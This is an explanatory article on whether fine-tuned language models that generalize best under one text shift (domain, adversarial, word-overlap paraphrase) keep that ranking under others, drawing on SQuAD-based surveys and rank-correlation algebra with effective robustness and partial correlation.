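# Do fine-tuned language models that generalize best under one text shift also do so under others?

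## The four tasks, the kinds of text shift, and what it means for a ranking to carry over

A fine-tuned language model is a general model of text trained further on labelled examples of one task, such as telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. Researchers test it on new examples from the same source, called in-distribution (ID) text, and on altered text or text from other sources, called out-of-distribution (OOD) text. Scores usually fall on OOD text, more for some models than for others, so it is tempting to choose among models by their OOD scores.

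Suppose a team has trained six sentiment classifiers on product reviews and has one OOD test set, made of film reviews. It deploys the classifier that scores best on that set. The classifier will then be used on tweets, complaints written to evade it, and ordinary complaints in odd wording, and the team has no labelled data for any of these. Even if all six classifiers lose twenty points on tweets, the one the team chose may still be the best one. The choice is wrong if the ranking changes, for example if the best classifier on film reviews is only fourth best on tweets.

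### How a candidate model comes about

Every candidate starts with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict missing or next words in a very large body of unlabelled text by adjusting its weights. Research on text shifts often uses the pretrained models BERT, which Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa, a version of BERT that Facebook trained for longer and on more text in 2019.

Fine-tuning then fits the network to a task. Engineers usually add a small output layer with one output per label and train the whole network on the labelled examples. Prompt-based fine-tuning uses the model's existing output layer instead. The engineer puts each input in a template, such as a review followed by "It was" and a blank, and trains the model to fill the blank with "great" or "terrible". In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) used hand-written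 templates to fine-tune T5-large, a Google model that takes in text and produces text, on four of their five tasks.

In-context learning doesn't change the model's weights. The user puts a few solved examples into the input, followed by the new case, and the model continues the pattern. One large model can give different answers depending on the examples, so this method also produces candidates for a ranking.

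### The four tasks

Question answering here means the extractive kind, where the model receives a passage and a question and must mark the words in the passage that answer it. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, built the standard training set by paying crowdworkers to write questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, which produced 107,785 question-answer pairs. For example, one paragraph on the weather comes with the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer "gravity". Evaluators score a model by exact match, which requires the same words as a reference answer, or by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. If a model marks "New York City" and the reference is "New York", it scores 0 on exact match and 0.8 on F1.

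A sentiment classifier labels text as positive, negative or, in some datasets, neutral. "The blender broke within a week" (an invented example) is negative.

In natural language inference (NLI), the input is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label indicates whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". The largest training sets are SNLI and MNLI. SNLI has 570,000 pairs, with premises taken from photo captions (*Targeted Adversarial Training for Natural Language Understanding*, 2021). MNLI covers ten genres of written and spoken English.

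Toxicity detection classifies comments as toxic or acceptable. A comment such as "People like you should not be allowed to vote" (also invented) would probably count as toxic, though human judges are more likely to disagree on this task than on the other three.

Datasets for the same task do not always have the same labels, which affects comparisons. Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* (IMDb) has 25,000 training and 25,000 test reviews with two labels. Yuan and colleagues ruled it out as a training source for their three-label sentiment suite because a classifier trained without neutral examples cannot predict the neutral label. They trained on Amazon reviews from 29 product categories instead.

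### Domain shift

The simplest way to shift text away from the training data is to change its source. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) did this in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* by rerunning the SQuAD procedure, with nearly the same crowdworker instructions and pay, on new Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen goods. The four resulting test sets, called SquadShifts, have roughly 8,000 to 10,000 questions each. For example, one newspaper passage about large families in the writer's neighbourhood comes with the question "How many kids did Robert F. Kennedy have?" and the answer "11". The task is the same as in SQuAD and the question is no harder, but the surrounding prose is different.

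Most domain shifts change more than the source of the text. For *NewsQA*, Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016) showed question writers only the headline and summary points of a CNN article, so that the questions would not simply repeat sentences in the text. Some questions are still short and plain, such as "Who was acquitted?", which *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reprints with the answer "A wealthy businessman". Others have no answer in the article. SearchQA differs more from SQuAD. For *SearchQA*, Dunn, Sagun and colleagues (2017) took clues from the television quiz *Jeopardy!* and collected about fifty Google snippets for each, in which the model must find the answer. A typical clue, which *Ask the Right Questions* (2017) cites, concerns a "Father of Our Country" who never chopped down a cherry tree (George Washington). A model that does badly on SearchQA may have trouble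 with quiz language, with fragmentary snippets or with the length of the input. Miller and colleagues raise the same objection to NewsQA, where human F1 differs by ten points from human F1 on SQuAD, because if people find one set harder, the source of the text cannot be the only thing that changed.

Text from a new source is not always harder for a model. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) separates background features, such as topic and style, from semantic features, the words that decide the label. Film reviews and book reviews differ greatly in background, but "best" and "beautifully" mean the same thing in both. The paper's RoBERTa classifier, fine-tuned on the short film-review sentences of SST-2, scored 93.8% on SST-2 and 94.4% on Yelp reviews of businesses. Performance did drop in NLI, where a model fine-tuned on SNLI went from 90.1%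 on SNLI's own captions to 77.9% on MNLI.

### Adversarial shift

Adversarial test sets contain items that somebody wrote, altered or selected because a model got them wrong. Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues built AdversarialQA (*Beat the AI*, 2020) by having crowdworkers write questions on SQuAD passages while a model answered live. Workers revised each question until the model's answer overlapped with the right one by no more than 40% F1. The team did this against three models, BiDAF (which predates BERT), BERT and RoBERTa, and collected 12,000 questions for each. Workers beat BiDAF with 59.4% of their questions and RoBERTa with 44.0%. The passages are still Wikipedia paragraphs from SQuAD, so only the questions shift.

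Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, built ANLI in a similar way, over three rounds with a stronger model each time. A writer received a passage and a target label and had to write a hypothesis that the model would misjudge. Other people then checked that the label was right. One passage describes melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. The writer's hypothesis, "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", contradicts the passage, but the model labelled it entailment.

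*DynaSent* (Potts, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to sentiment in two rounds, which *Emotions are Subtle* (2021) describes. In the first round, a RoBERTa classifier picked out difficult sentences from existing text, and people checked the labels. In the second, crowdworkers wrote their own sentences to fool a stronger classifier.

Figures from Yuan and colleagues help show how much adversarial selection differs from a change of source alone. Yuan and colleagues measured the similarity of two datasets by averaging the numerical representations of the texts in each and comparing the averages on a scale up to 100. DynaSent and Yelp were one of the closest pairs in the sentiment group, with a score of 89. Yet T5-large, fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, scored 89.3% on Yelp and 47.4% on DynaSent. Some of that gap may come from length, since the Yelp reviews average 132 words and the DynaSent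 sentences 14, but a change of topic can hardly explain it.

### Two things called paraphrase shift

Researchers use "paraphrase" for two tests that require opposite behaviour. One is rewording, where the tester changes "Flights from New York to Florida" to "Flights to Florida from NYC", and a good model gives the same answer to both because the meaning is the same. The other uses pairs with high word overlap but different meanings, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York", which a good model must tell apart.

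Both flight examples come from *PAWS*, the best-known overlap test, which Zhang, Baldridge and He built in 2019. They swapped words within real sentences, kept the results that a language model scored as natural English, added pairs made by translating sentences into German and back, and had five people judge each pair. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" are labeled "not a paraphrase". PAWS belongs to a fifth task, paraphrase identification, whose usual training set consists of pairs of questions from the website Quora, but it often appears beside NLI tests because both tasks compare two sentences.

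HANS applies the overlap test to NLI itself. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models judge entailment by shared words. To test this, they wrote thirty sentence templates and generated 1,000 pairs from each. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the templates and the wrong answer for the rest. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", although every word of the hypothesis is in the premise.

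Keeping the two tests apart matters because they can rank models differently. A model that ignores word order would be very stable when a tester only rearranges a sentence, but would do very badly on PAWS. Grouping the tests together could therefore hide a reversal in the rankings or falsely suggest that they agree. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, treat rewording as a form of adversarial attack and place PAWS and HANS among tests of dataset bias, meaning patterns that predict the label only in the training data. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, make a similar distinction for newer models, placing rewording under sensitivity to prompts and word overlap under misleading correlations.

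### The test sets side by side

The table places the main sets by task and by family. A dash means that none of these sets fills the slot.

| Task | Usual training source | Domain shift | Adversarial shift | Paraphrase shift (word overlap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | SQuAD (Wikipedia) | SquadShifts (newspaper, Reddit, Amazon); NewsQA (CNN); SearchQA (quiz clues and search snippets) | AdversarialQA | — |
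| Sentiment | SST-2 or IMDb (film reviews); Amazon (product reviews) | Any of the three for a model trained on another; SemEval (tweets) | DynaSent | — |
| Natural language inference | MNLI (ten genres); SNLI (photo captions) | Each for a model trained on the other | ANLI | HANS |
| Paraphrase identification | Quora question pairs | — | — | PAWS |
| Toxicity | Civil Comments (public comments on a comment platform) | Implicit Hate (tweets); ToxiGen (text by GPT-3) | AdvCivil | — |

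Some entries could be classified differently. SST-2 and IMDb both consist of film reviews, and Yuan and colleagues found them nearly as alike as DynaSent and Yelp, so moving between them is a weak shift at best. The third round of ANLI adds news, fiction and court transcripts to the Wikipedia passages, so it combines a domain shift with the adversarial one.

The toxicity sets fit the scheme least well. Implicit Hate is a domain shift because it comes from Twitter, but it also includes hateful posts without obvious keywords, which can get past a detector that relies on those words. ToxiGen consists of subtly toxic statements that the language model GPT-3 generated about 13 minority groups, so it differs from Civil Comments in author, subject and indirectness all at once. AdvCivil is clearly adversarial, because Yuan and colleagues made it by running automated attacks on Civil Comments.

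### Measuring whether a ranking carries over

Ranking transfer is the degree to which the order of models on one OOD test set matches their order on another. The usual measure is a rank correlation, which runs from -1 for a reversed order to 1 for the same order. One such correlation, Kendall's tau, is the number of model pairs that keep their order on both test sets minus the number that switch, divided by the total number of pairs.

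Say that models A, B, C and D finish in that order on newspaper questions and in the order A, C, B, D on Reddit questions. Four models make six pairs. Only B and C trade places, and the other five pairs keep their order, so

tau = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

Spearman's rho, the other common measure, is based on how many places each model moves between rankings. In this example, B and C each move one place, so rho is 0.8. Rho and tau have different values for the same small disagreement, so a rho from one study is not directly comparable to a tau from another.

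With four models, a tau of 0.67 is weak evidence that a ranking carries over. Four of the 24 possible orders differ from a given order by at most one pair, so chance alone produces a tau of 0.67 or higher one time in six. Tau also gives every pair the same weight. If A and B had traded places instead of B and C, tau would still be 0.67, but a team that deploys only the top model would have picked the wrong one.

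Scores near chance cause a worse problem. On a test with three equally common labels, guessing gets 33%. If two models are both guessing on 1,000 items, luck will typically separate them by a point or two, and their order will be unrelated to their order on any other test. Scores on several adversarial sets are close to chance by design. Potts and colleagues intended the best models they could develop to score at chance on the DynaSent test items. When Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned models on MNLI and tested them on ANLI, accuracy stayed roughly between 28% and 38%, even as accuracy on MNLI climbed to around 90%. A low tau between ANLI and another test set may therefore mean only that all the models in the pool scored near chance on ANLI.

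When models score below chance, their ranking can depend on which model the writers were trying to fool. Nie and colleagues report scores for a BERT and a RoBERTa model fine-tuned only on SNLI and MNLI. RoBERTa did better on both of those datasets. On the first round of ANLI, RoBERTa scored 47.6% and BERT scored zero, because the writers were trying to fool BERT and the test includes only items that BERT got wrong. In the third round the writers were trying to fool RoBERTa models, and BERT scored higher, 28.8% to 22.1%. With 1,200 test items, that gap is too large to be random variation. It reflects how the test was made, so it isn't evidence that BERT is more robust.

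HANS and PAWS also have floors, scores that a program can reach by guessing or by always giving the same answer. The models that McCoy and colleagues tested got nearly every HANS item right where the word-overlap shortcut works and, in most cases, fewer than one in ten where it fails. Their average over both halves is therefore near 50%, the same as a coin toss, so models should be ranked on the half where the shortcut fails. On the Quora part of PAWS, a BERT model without PAWS training scored 33%. About 31% of those pairs are true paraphrases, so a program that answered "paraphrase" every time would have done almost as well.

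A high tau can also mislead. If the pool runs from BiDAF to RoBERTa, the models that are better at the task will tend to be better on nearly any text, and the rankings will agree for that reason alone. Researchers correct for this with effective robustness, the difference between a model's OOD score and the OOD score its ID score predicts, or with partial correlation, which removes the part of two OOD scores that the ID score explains. The team with six sentiment classifiers can count on less agreement than such a pool suggests, because models from one team and one training set are likely to have nearly equal ID scores, which leaves little to keep their order the same from one shift to the next.

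## How shared in-distribution accuracy makes rankings agree

If a model's OOD score depended only on its ID score, and rose with it, every OOD test set would rank a pool of models in the same order. Image classifiers often come close to this. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 3,000 image models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and found that OOD accuracy usually rises almost linearly with ID accuracy. The evidence on text comes from later surveys of question-answering, sentiment and inference models.

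### A straight line on stretched axes

One of their tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set that other researchers built in much the same way. Across 1,060 models, a straight line relating scores on the two sets accounted for 99.7% of the variation in scores on the new one. For 162 models that classify satellite images, tested on images from later years, the figure was 98.4%. The models lost a predictable amount of accuracy on the new images. Changing a network's size, stopping its training early or giving it less training data changed its accuracy on both the original and new images, but hardly ever moved it off the line.

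The fit is this good only after rescaling both axes. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and a one-point gain matters more near that limit than in the middle, since going from 98% to 99% removes half of the remaining errors. The probit transform replaces each accuracy with the value below which that share of a standard normal distribution lies, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. On this scale, the step from 98% to 99% is about as long as the step from 50% to 60%. The logit, log(p/(1 − p)) for accuracy p, has a similar effect. Neither transform changes the order of the models, so Kendall's tau stays the same, but the ordinary (Pearson) correlation changes because it depends on the distances between them.

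Some shifts have no such line. Miller and colleagues also trained models to find tumours in tissue images and tested them on images from a hospital not in the training data. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new hospital's images.

### Why there should be a line at all

*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) offers a simple explanation, meant as an illustration rather than the true cause. If the old and new test sets mix easy and hard images in different proportions, and a model's accuracy on the hard images rises linearly with its accuracy on the easy ones, then its overall accuracies on the two sets are both linear functions of its accuracy on the easy images, and so of each other.

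The model that Miller and colleagues propose is more exact. There are two classes, and the examples of each form a round cloud in a space of d dimensions. The clouds have their centres at μ and −μ and the same spread σ. A linear classifier divides the space with a flat boundary whose direction is θ. Its ID accuracy, in probit units, is

z = θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ).

The shift multiplies μ by α, adds a step of length β in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the spread by γ. The OOD accuracy, again in probit units, is then

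(α/γ)·z + (β/γσ)·(θ·Δ/‖θ‖).

The first term is a straight line in z with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The second term differs between classifiers, but it is close to zero because in a space of many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction. Its likely size shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. In the paper's simulation, d is 100,000 and the slope is 0.7, so a classifier with 84% ID accuracy should get about 76% OOD, and one with 98% should get about 92%.

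The argument holds only if Δ is independent of the classifier. If someone chooses the direction that most hurts a trained classifier, the second term no longer vanishes. When Miller and colleagues did this in simulation, a step of length 0.03 was enough to break the line, most of all for the classifier they had targeted. AdversarialQA and ANLI were written against particular models in much this way, so the theory gives no reason to expect a line on those sets. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives a direct example with ImageNet-A, which contains only photographs that one network, ResNet-50, got wrong. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs scored near chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra point of ordinary accuracy came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A.

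Pretraining can also break the independence, because the pretraining data may resemble the shifted data. On wildlife camera photographs, though not on satellite images, pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch. Every fine-tuned language model is pretrained, so a pool of models pretrained on different corpora may follow several lines.

If the clouds are longer in some directions than in others, the shift also has to preserve their shape, though it can change their overall size. Miller and colleagues checked this by adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images. The line accounted for 44% of the variation in OOD scores when the noise was equally strong in all directions, and 93% when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

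Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, derive the linear trend without assuming that the data form clouds. They start from the fact that image models make similar mistakes. In every pair drawn from 66 ImageNet models, fewer than 9% of the images were ones that the weaker model got right and the stronger one got wrong. For three-quarters of the pairs, the share was below 5%. They prove that if this share is zero and the shift isn't too large, the accuracies must lie near a line.

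In one of their counterexamples, three models score 60%, 70% and 80% on the old data and make their mistakes independently. After a shift about as large as that from ImageNet to its replication, they score 65%, 57% and 83%, so the two weaker models trade places. In the other, the stronger model in any pair gets right everything the weaker one does, on both the old data and the new. The shift is large, and the scores go from 60%, 70% and 80% to 50%, 90% and 90%. The rankings still agree even though the scores are far from a line. No pair can reverse, because a model that gets right everything another does cannot score lower.

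### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues use the line as a baseline. Their example has one model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher OOD score, but it started ten points ahead and kept only one of them. To separate the two effects, they fit a curve β to models with no special robustness training, so that β(x) is the usual OOD accuracy of a model whose ID accuracy is x, and define

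effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy).

(This β is unrelated to the β in the cloud model.) A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero. A model with a positive value is not necessarily good, because a training method can raise effective robustness while lowering both scores. The value also depends on which models set the baseline. For instance, *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) uses fully fine-tuned models and logit axes.

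Taori and colleagues report effective robustness in points of accuracy. The algebra below is easier on the rescaled axes, where effective robustness is the residual, or the vertical distance from the line.

### Two OOD test sets, one pool

Call the rescaled ID score z and the rescaled scores on two OOD test sets y1 and y2. If both follow a line,

y1 = a1 + b1·z + e1
y2 = a2 + b2·z + e2,

where e1 and e2 are the residuals and are independent of z. The intercepts a1 and a2 drop out of any correlation. The two scores vary together because both contain z, and also because their residuals may be related, so

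corr(y1, y2) = (b1·b2·var(z) + cov(e1, e2)) / (sd(y1)·sd(y2)).

The term with var(z) depends on the candidate pool as much as on the test sets, so the rankings on the same two test sets can agree for one pool and disagree for another.

An example with invented values shows the size of the effect. If both slopes are 1 and the residuals are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, a model with 84% ID accuracy typically gets between 76% and 90% OOD when the intercepts are zero. In a wide pool, where z has a standard deviation of 1 and mean ID accuracy is 84%, most models have ID accuracy between 50% and 98%, and the correlation is 1/1.09 = 0.92. In a narrow pool with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1, most models lie between 82% and 86%, and the correlation is 0.01/0.10 = 0.10.

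If two scores are jointly normal with correlation r, then tau = (2/π)·arcsin(r), and the chance that a random pair of models has the same order on both scores is (1 + tau)/2. The table also includes cases where the residuals are correlated. All of its numbers are calculated from the assumed values, not measured.

| Correlation of residuals | Wide pool: r | Wide pool: pairs that keep their order | Narrow pool: r | Narrow pool: pairs that keep their order |
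|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 91% | 0.55 | 69% |
| 0 | 0.92 | 87% | 0.10 | 53% |
| −0.5 | 0.88 | 84% | −0.35 | 39% |

In the wide pool, the correlation between residuals barely affects how well the rankings agree. Even when models that score above the line for one test set tend to score below the line for the other, 84% of model pairs keep their order. In the narrow pool, that correlation determines whether the first test set is useful, nearly useless or misleading for predicting rankings on the second.

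Agreement between rankings depends on the spread of ID scores relative to the spread of the residuals. If the two spreads are equal and the residuals are independent, r is 0.5 and two in three pairs of models keep their order. With lines as tight as the one for CIFAR-10.2, the residuals would have a standard deviation of about 0.055 in the wide pool, and if they stayed that small, even the narrow pool would reach a correlation of 0.77. A team with six similar classifiers therefore needs to know how far models scatter around the line on its task, which it can't learn from a high correlation in someone else's wide pool.

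By the same algebra, if the residuals are independent, the ID score predicts the score on the second OOD set better than the first OOD score does, because the first OOD score adds its own scatter. In the narrow pool, ranking by ID score matches the order on the second set for 60% of model pairs, compared with 53% for ranking by the first OOD score. An OOD test set predicts better than the ID score only if its residuals are positively correlated with those on the other OOD set.

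### Which correlation to ask for

Partial correlation measures exactly that. For two OOD sets it is the correlation of e1 with e2. It can also be computed from the three ordinary correlations:

partial r = (r12 − r1z·r2z) / √((1 − r1z²)(1 − r2z²)).

In the wide pool (the table's bottom row), the raw correlation r12 is 0.876 and each OOD score has a correlation of 0.958 with z, so the partial correlation is −0.5. This negative relationship can't be seen from the raw correlation alone. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026) apply partial correlation to checkpoints from single fine-tuning runs.

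Raw agreement measures whether the model that does better under one shift also does better under another. This is the right measure for a team choosing which of its models to deploy, provided the team measures agreement on a pool of models like its own. It doesn't matter to users whether the best model leads because of general accuracy or because of robustness in particular.

Partial correlation measures whether an advantage beyond ID accuracy carries over from one shift to another. Researchers who claim that a new training method makes models robust need this measure, because a method that only raises ID accuracy would also raise most OOD scores. It is also the right measure for anyone choosing among models with nearly equal ID scores. For such models, the raw correlation is close to the partial one, since the two converge as var(z) shrinks towards zero.

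On images, the advantage often fails to carry over. Taori and colleagues compared models' effective robustness on artificially altered photographs and on ImageNet-V2, a new set of ordinary photographs. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions such as blur and simulated fog, and −0.05 for adversarial changes to the pixels. Residuals this weakly correlated would put a pool of models close to the middle row of the table.

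### Falling lines, curves and noisy tests

So far both slopes have been positive. If accuracy falls on only one of the OOD sets as ID accuracy rises, b1·b2 is negative, and a wide spread of ID accuracy makes the two OOD rankings disagree. If accuracy falls on both sets, the OOD rankings agree with each other but reverse the ID ranking. If all models score near chance on one set, its slope is close to zero, and the spread of ID accuracy has almost no effect on whether the OOD rankings agree.

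OOD accuracy sometimes falls as ID accuracy rises. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer of tissue classifiers for one to ten epochs (passes through the training data). They found that, from a given pretrained network, longer training often raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy. When they plotted only the ten-epoch models from all the pretrained networks together, the trade-off disappeared, and the points formed a vertical streak, with similar ID accuracy but differing OOD accuracy. Earlier surveys may have missed such trade-offs because of the models they included.

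A shortcut that works only on the ID data can make ID and OOD accuracy move in opposite directions, although a shortcut alone may not be enough. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which region was a clue to the label. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when the labels were clean, but moved in opposite directions when many training labels were wrong and the models had memorized them. When training stopped before the models memorized the wrong labels, the two accuracies rose together again, though less tightly.

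Shortcuts can also make the trend between ID and OOD accuracy curve. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, trained 500 image models per dataset on a mixture of 90% majority and 10% minority examples, then tested them on an even mixture. Probit axes straightened the trend when there was no shortcut, but not when a shortcut linked background to label. In that case, over part of the trend's range, models improved on the majority while getting worse on the minority. For example, a model that gained two points on the majority and lost four on the minority would gain 1.4 points of ID accuracy and lose one point of OOD accuracy.

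A curved trend doesn't harm raw rank agreement as long as it keeps rising, but it can badly distort a partial correlation. If we add a bend of 0.2·z² to both OOD scores in the wide pool and keep the true residuals independent, a straight-line fit leaves the same bend in both sets of residuals, and the partial correlation is 0.47 instead of zero. If the two trends bend in opposite directions, it is −0.47. Fitting a flexible curve avoids this, and Boglioni and colleagues do so because their straight-line fits left trends in the residuals. In the narrow pool, the bend is too slight to matter.

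Noisy test sets distort both correlations. At 84% accuracy on 1,000 items, a score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, or 0.05 on the probit scale, which is half the spread of the narrow pool. Noise in the OOD scores pulls both correlations towards zero. Noise in the ID score can inflate the partial correlation, because a model that scores too low on the ID test by chance will seem to do better than its ID score predicts on both OOD sets. In the narrow pool with tight lines (residuals of 0.055), an ID test of 1,000 items would turn a true partial correlation of zero into one of about 0.38, even if the OOD scores were measured perfectly.

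## Surveys of many question-answering models

Two large surveys have tested question-answering models on several new sources of text, one with more than 100 models in 2020 and one with more than 350 in 2022. In both, most models fine-tuned on SQuAD fall close to a single line when their scores on a new source are plotted against their SQuAD scores, so a model that does better on SQuAD usually also does better on newspapers, forum posts and product reviews. This holds for weak and strong models alike. Among models with nearly equal SQuAD scores, the ranking on one source predicts the ranking on another much less reliably.

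### Four test sets from one procedure

Miller and colleagues designed SquadShifts so that only the source of the passages would change. They took 48 Wikipedia articles that SQuAD had not used, as they stood around SQuAD's release in June 2016, and added New York Times articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016 and Amazon reviews. They matched the length of the passages to SQuAD's. For each passage, one crowdworker wrote up to five questions, and at least two others answered them. The new Wikipedia set served as a control, because a large drop in scores there would have suggested that the cause was the new crowdworkers, or years of tuning models to the SQuAD test set, rather than a change of text.

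The team took the models from SQuAD's public leaderboard and ran each one exactly as submitted. Their SQuAD scores range from 54.7 to 95.1 F1. Most are older designs that do not use BERT. The best are mainly variants of BERT and of XLNet, a pretrained model from 2019.

| New test set | Mean loss, models (F1) | Mean loss, people (F1) | Slope of the line | Variation the line explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
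| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 | 99% |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 97% |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 90% |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 89% |

The human answers came from three of the paper's authors, who practised on 500 SQuAD questions and then answered about 1,000 from each set. They scored above 91 F1 on every set, so unanswerable questions alone do not explain the models' losses on Reddit and Amazon. A different mix of answer types, such as more names or numbers, would account for only two or three of the fourteen points lost on Reddit. Differences in sentence structure and in the reasoning required also explained little.

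A slope above 1 means that models differ more on the new test set than on SQuAD. Two models one point apart on SQuAD are typically 1.36 points apart on Amazon reviews. On probit axes, the line explains 94% of the variation for both Reddit and Amazon. If the residuals on Reddit and Amazon were independent and the scores roughly normal, about 89% of model pairs would have the same order on both.

### How well the order held

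Miller and colleagues list every model's score and rank on every set but give no rank correlations between the sets. The values of Spearman's rho below are calculated from those lists.

| Pair of test sets | All models (96 to 112) | 23 models above 90 F1 on SQuAD | 11 models between 90.6 and 92.0 F1 on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD and New York Times | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| SQuAD and Reddit | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
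| SQuAD and Amazon | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| New York Times and Reddit | about 0.9 or more | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| New York Times and Amazon | about 0.9 or more | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Reddit and Amazon | about 0.9 or more | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The lower bounds in the first column follow from the three values above them, because two rankings that both match the SQuAD order this closely cannot differ much from each other. The two smaller pools leave out two entries that each match another entry's scores on all four new sets and are probably duplicates. Including them would raise the narrowest pool's rho between Reddit and Amazon from 0.81 to 0.88.

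The strong agreement in the first column mostly reflects four years of progress, because that pool includes systems from 2016 as well as XLNet. The second column is closer to the choice a team faces, because nearly all of its models are fine-tuned language models. However, XLNet alone lowers some of the correlations in that column. It came first on SQuAD and on the new Wikipedia set, but it was 34th of 104 on the New York Times, 21st on Reddit and seventh on Amazon. On the newspaper questions it scored 84.4 F1 but only 50.9% exact match, so it often marked words that overlapped with the answer without matching it. The researchers suspected unusual characters in the text, but replacing them made no difference, and a variant called XLNet-123 didn't have the problem. Without XLNet, the correlation between SQuAD and the New York Times in this pool rises from 0.65 to 0.89, and the one between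 Reddit and Amazon rises from 0.88 to 0.96.

In the narrowest pool, models rank similarly on SQuAD and the New York Times set, and similarly on Reddit and Amazon, but a model's rank on one pair is a poor guide to its rank on the other. For example, EL-BERT scored slightly higher than BERT with a sparse transformer on SQuAD (91.8 to 91.6) and the New York Times (88.5 to 88.3), but lower on Reddit (78.2 to 81.1) and Amazon (77.2 to 80.0).

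The residuals for these 11 models are positively correlated, and the Reddit ranking predicts the Amazon ranking far better than the SQuAD ranking does. The best model on Reddit was also the best on Amazon, while the SQuAD leader was only fifth on both. A likely reason is that newspaper articles and Wikipedia pages are edited, while Reddit posts and Amazon reviews come straight from ordinary users. The team labelled 192 questions from each set by hand and found that about one in five on Reddit and Amazon required world knowledge to connect the wording of the question with that of the passage, compared with fewer than one in ten on SQuAD and the New York Times.

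With only 11 models, a rho below about 0.6 could easily be due to chance. Sampling noise also makes the newspaper ranking uncertain, because ten of the 11 models scored between 88.2 and 88.9 there, and each score has a 95% interval of more than half a point in either direction. The contrast between 0.81 and 0.16 is suggestive, but confirming it would take a larger pool of closely matched models.

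### Models that leave the line

Five more models came from a 2019 competition in which developers trained on six question-answering datasets, including SQuAD. All five ranked higher on newspaper, Reddit and Amazon text than on SQuAD. Delphi, fourth on SQuAD, was first on all three. HierAtt and BERT-Multi-Finetune, both from the middle of the SQuAD ranking, rose 10 to 13 places on each of the three. Miller and colleagues point out that several of these models gained little or nothing in robustness, and the gains in F1 were modest for most of them. But when broader training data helped, it helped on all three sources, so a team could have detected the benefit by testing on any one of them.

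The team also tested the leaderboard models on AddSent, an adversarial attack that Robin Jia and Percy Liang published in 2017. For each SQuAD question, a program generates up to five distracting sentences, and crowdworkers discard any that are ungrammatical or contradict the right answer. The tester then adds the sentence that lowers the model's score most. AddSent scores fit the line less closely than Reddit and Amazon scores did. On probit axes, the line explained 82% of the variation in F1, compared with 94% for Reddit and Amazon. If the residuals were independent, AddSent and Amazon would put about 84% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 89% for Reddit and Amazon.

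Choosing the worst sentence for each model accounts for only a small part of the scatter. When the tester instead added one of the five sentences at random, the line explained 79% of the variation on ordinary axes, up from 73% but below the 89% for Amazon reviews. Models that do equally well on SQuAD therefore seem to differ in how easily a distracting sentence misleads them, even when the sentence is chosen at random.

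### More than 350 models on 15 shifts

Awadalla and colleagues kept SQuAD as the ID dataset but tested a wider range of models and shifts. Their models have between 11 million and 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and include BERT, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-2 and Meta's OPT family of text generators. The 15 OOD sets are NewsQA, SearchQA, the four SquadShifts sets and nine others, which cover sources such as English exams, film plots, medical articles and trivia. The main plot shows each model's F1 on SQuAD against its average F1 over the 15 sets, on logit axes, with the fully fine-tuned models as the baseline.

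Architecture made no visible difference to effective robustness. Encoder-only models such as BERT read the whole passage at once, while decoder-only models such as GPT-2 process it from left to right and predict the next word. T5 combines an encoder with a decoder. All three types fell on the same line after the team gave them an output layer that marks the answer in the passage and fine-tuned them on SQuAD. But the types were pretrained on different text, so effects of architecture and pretraining could have cancelled each other out.

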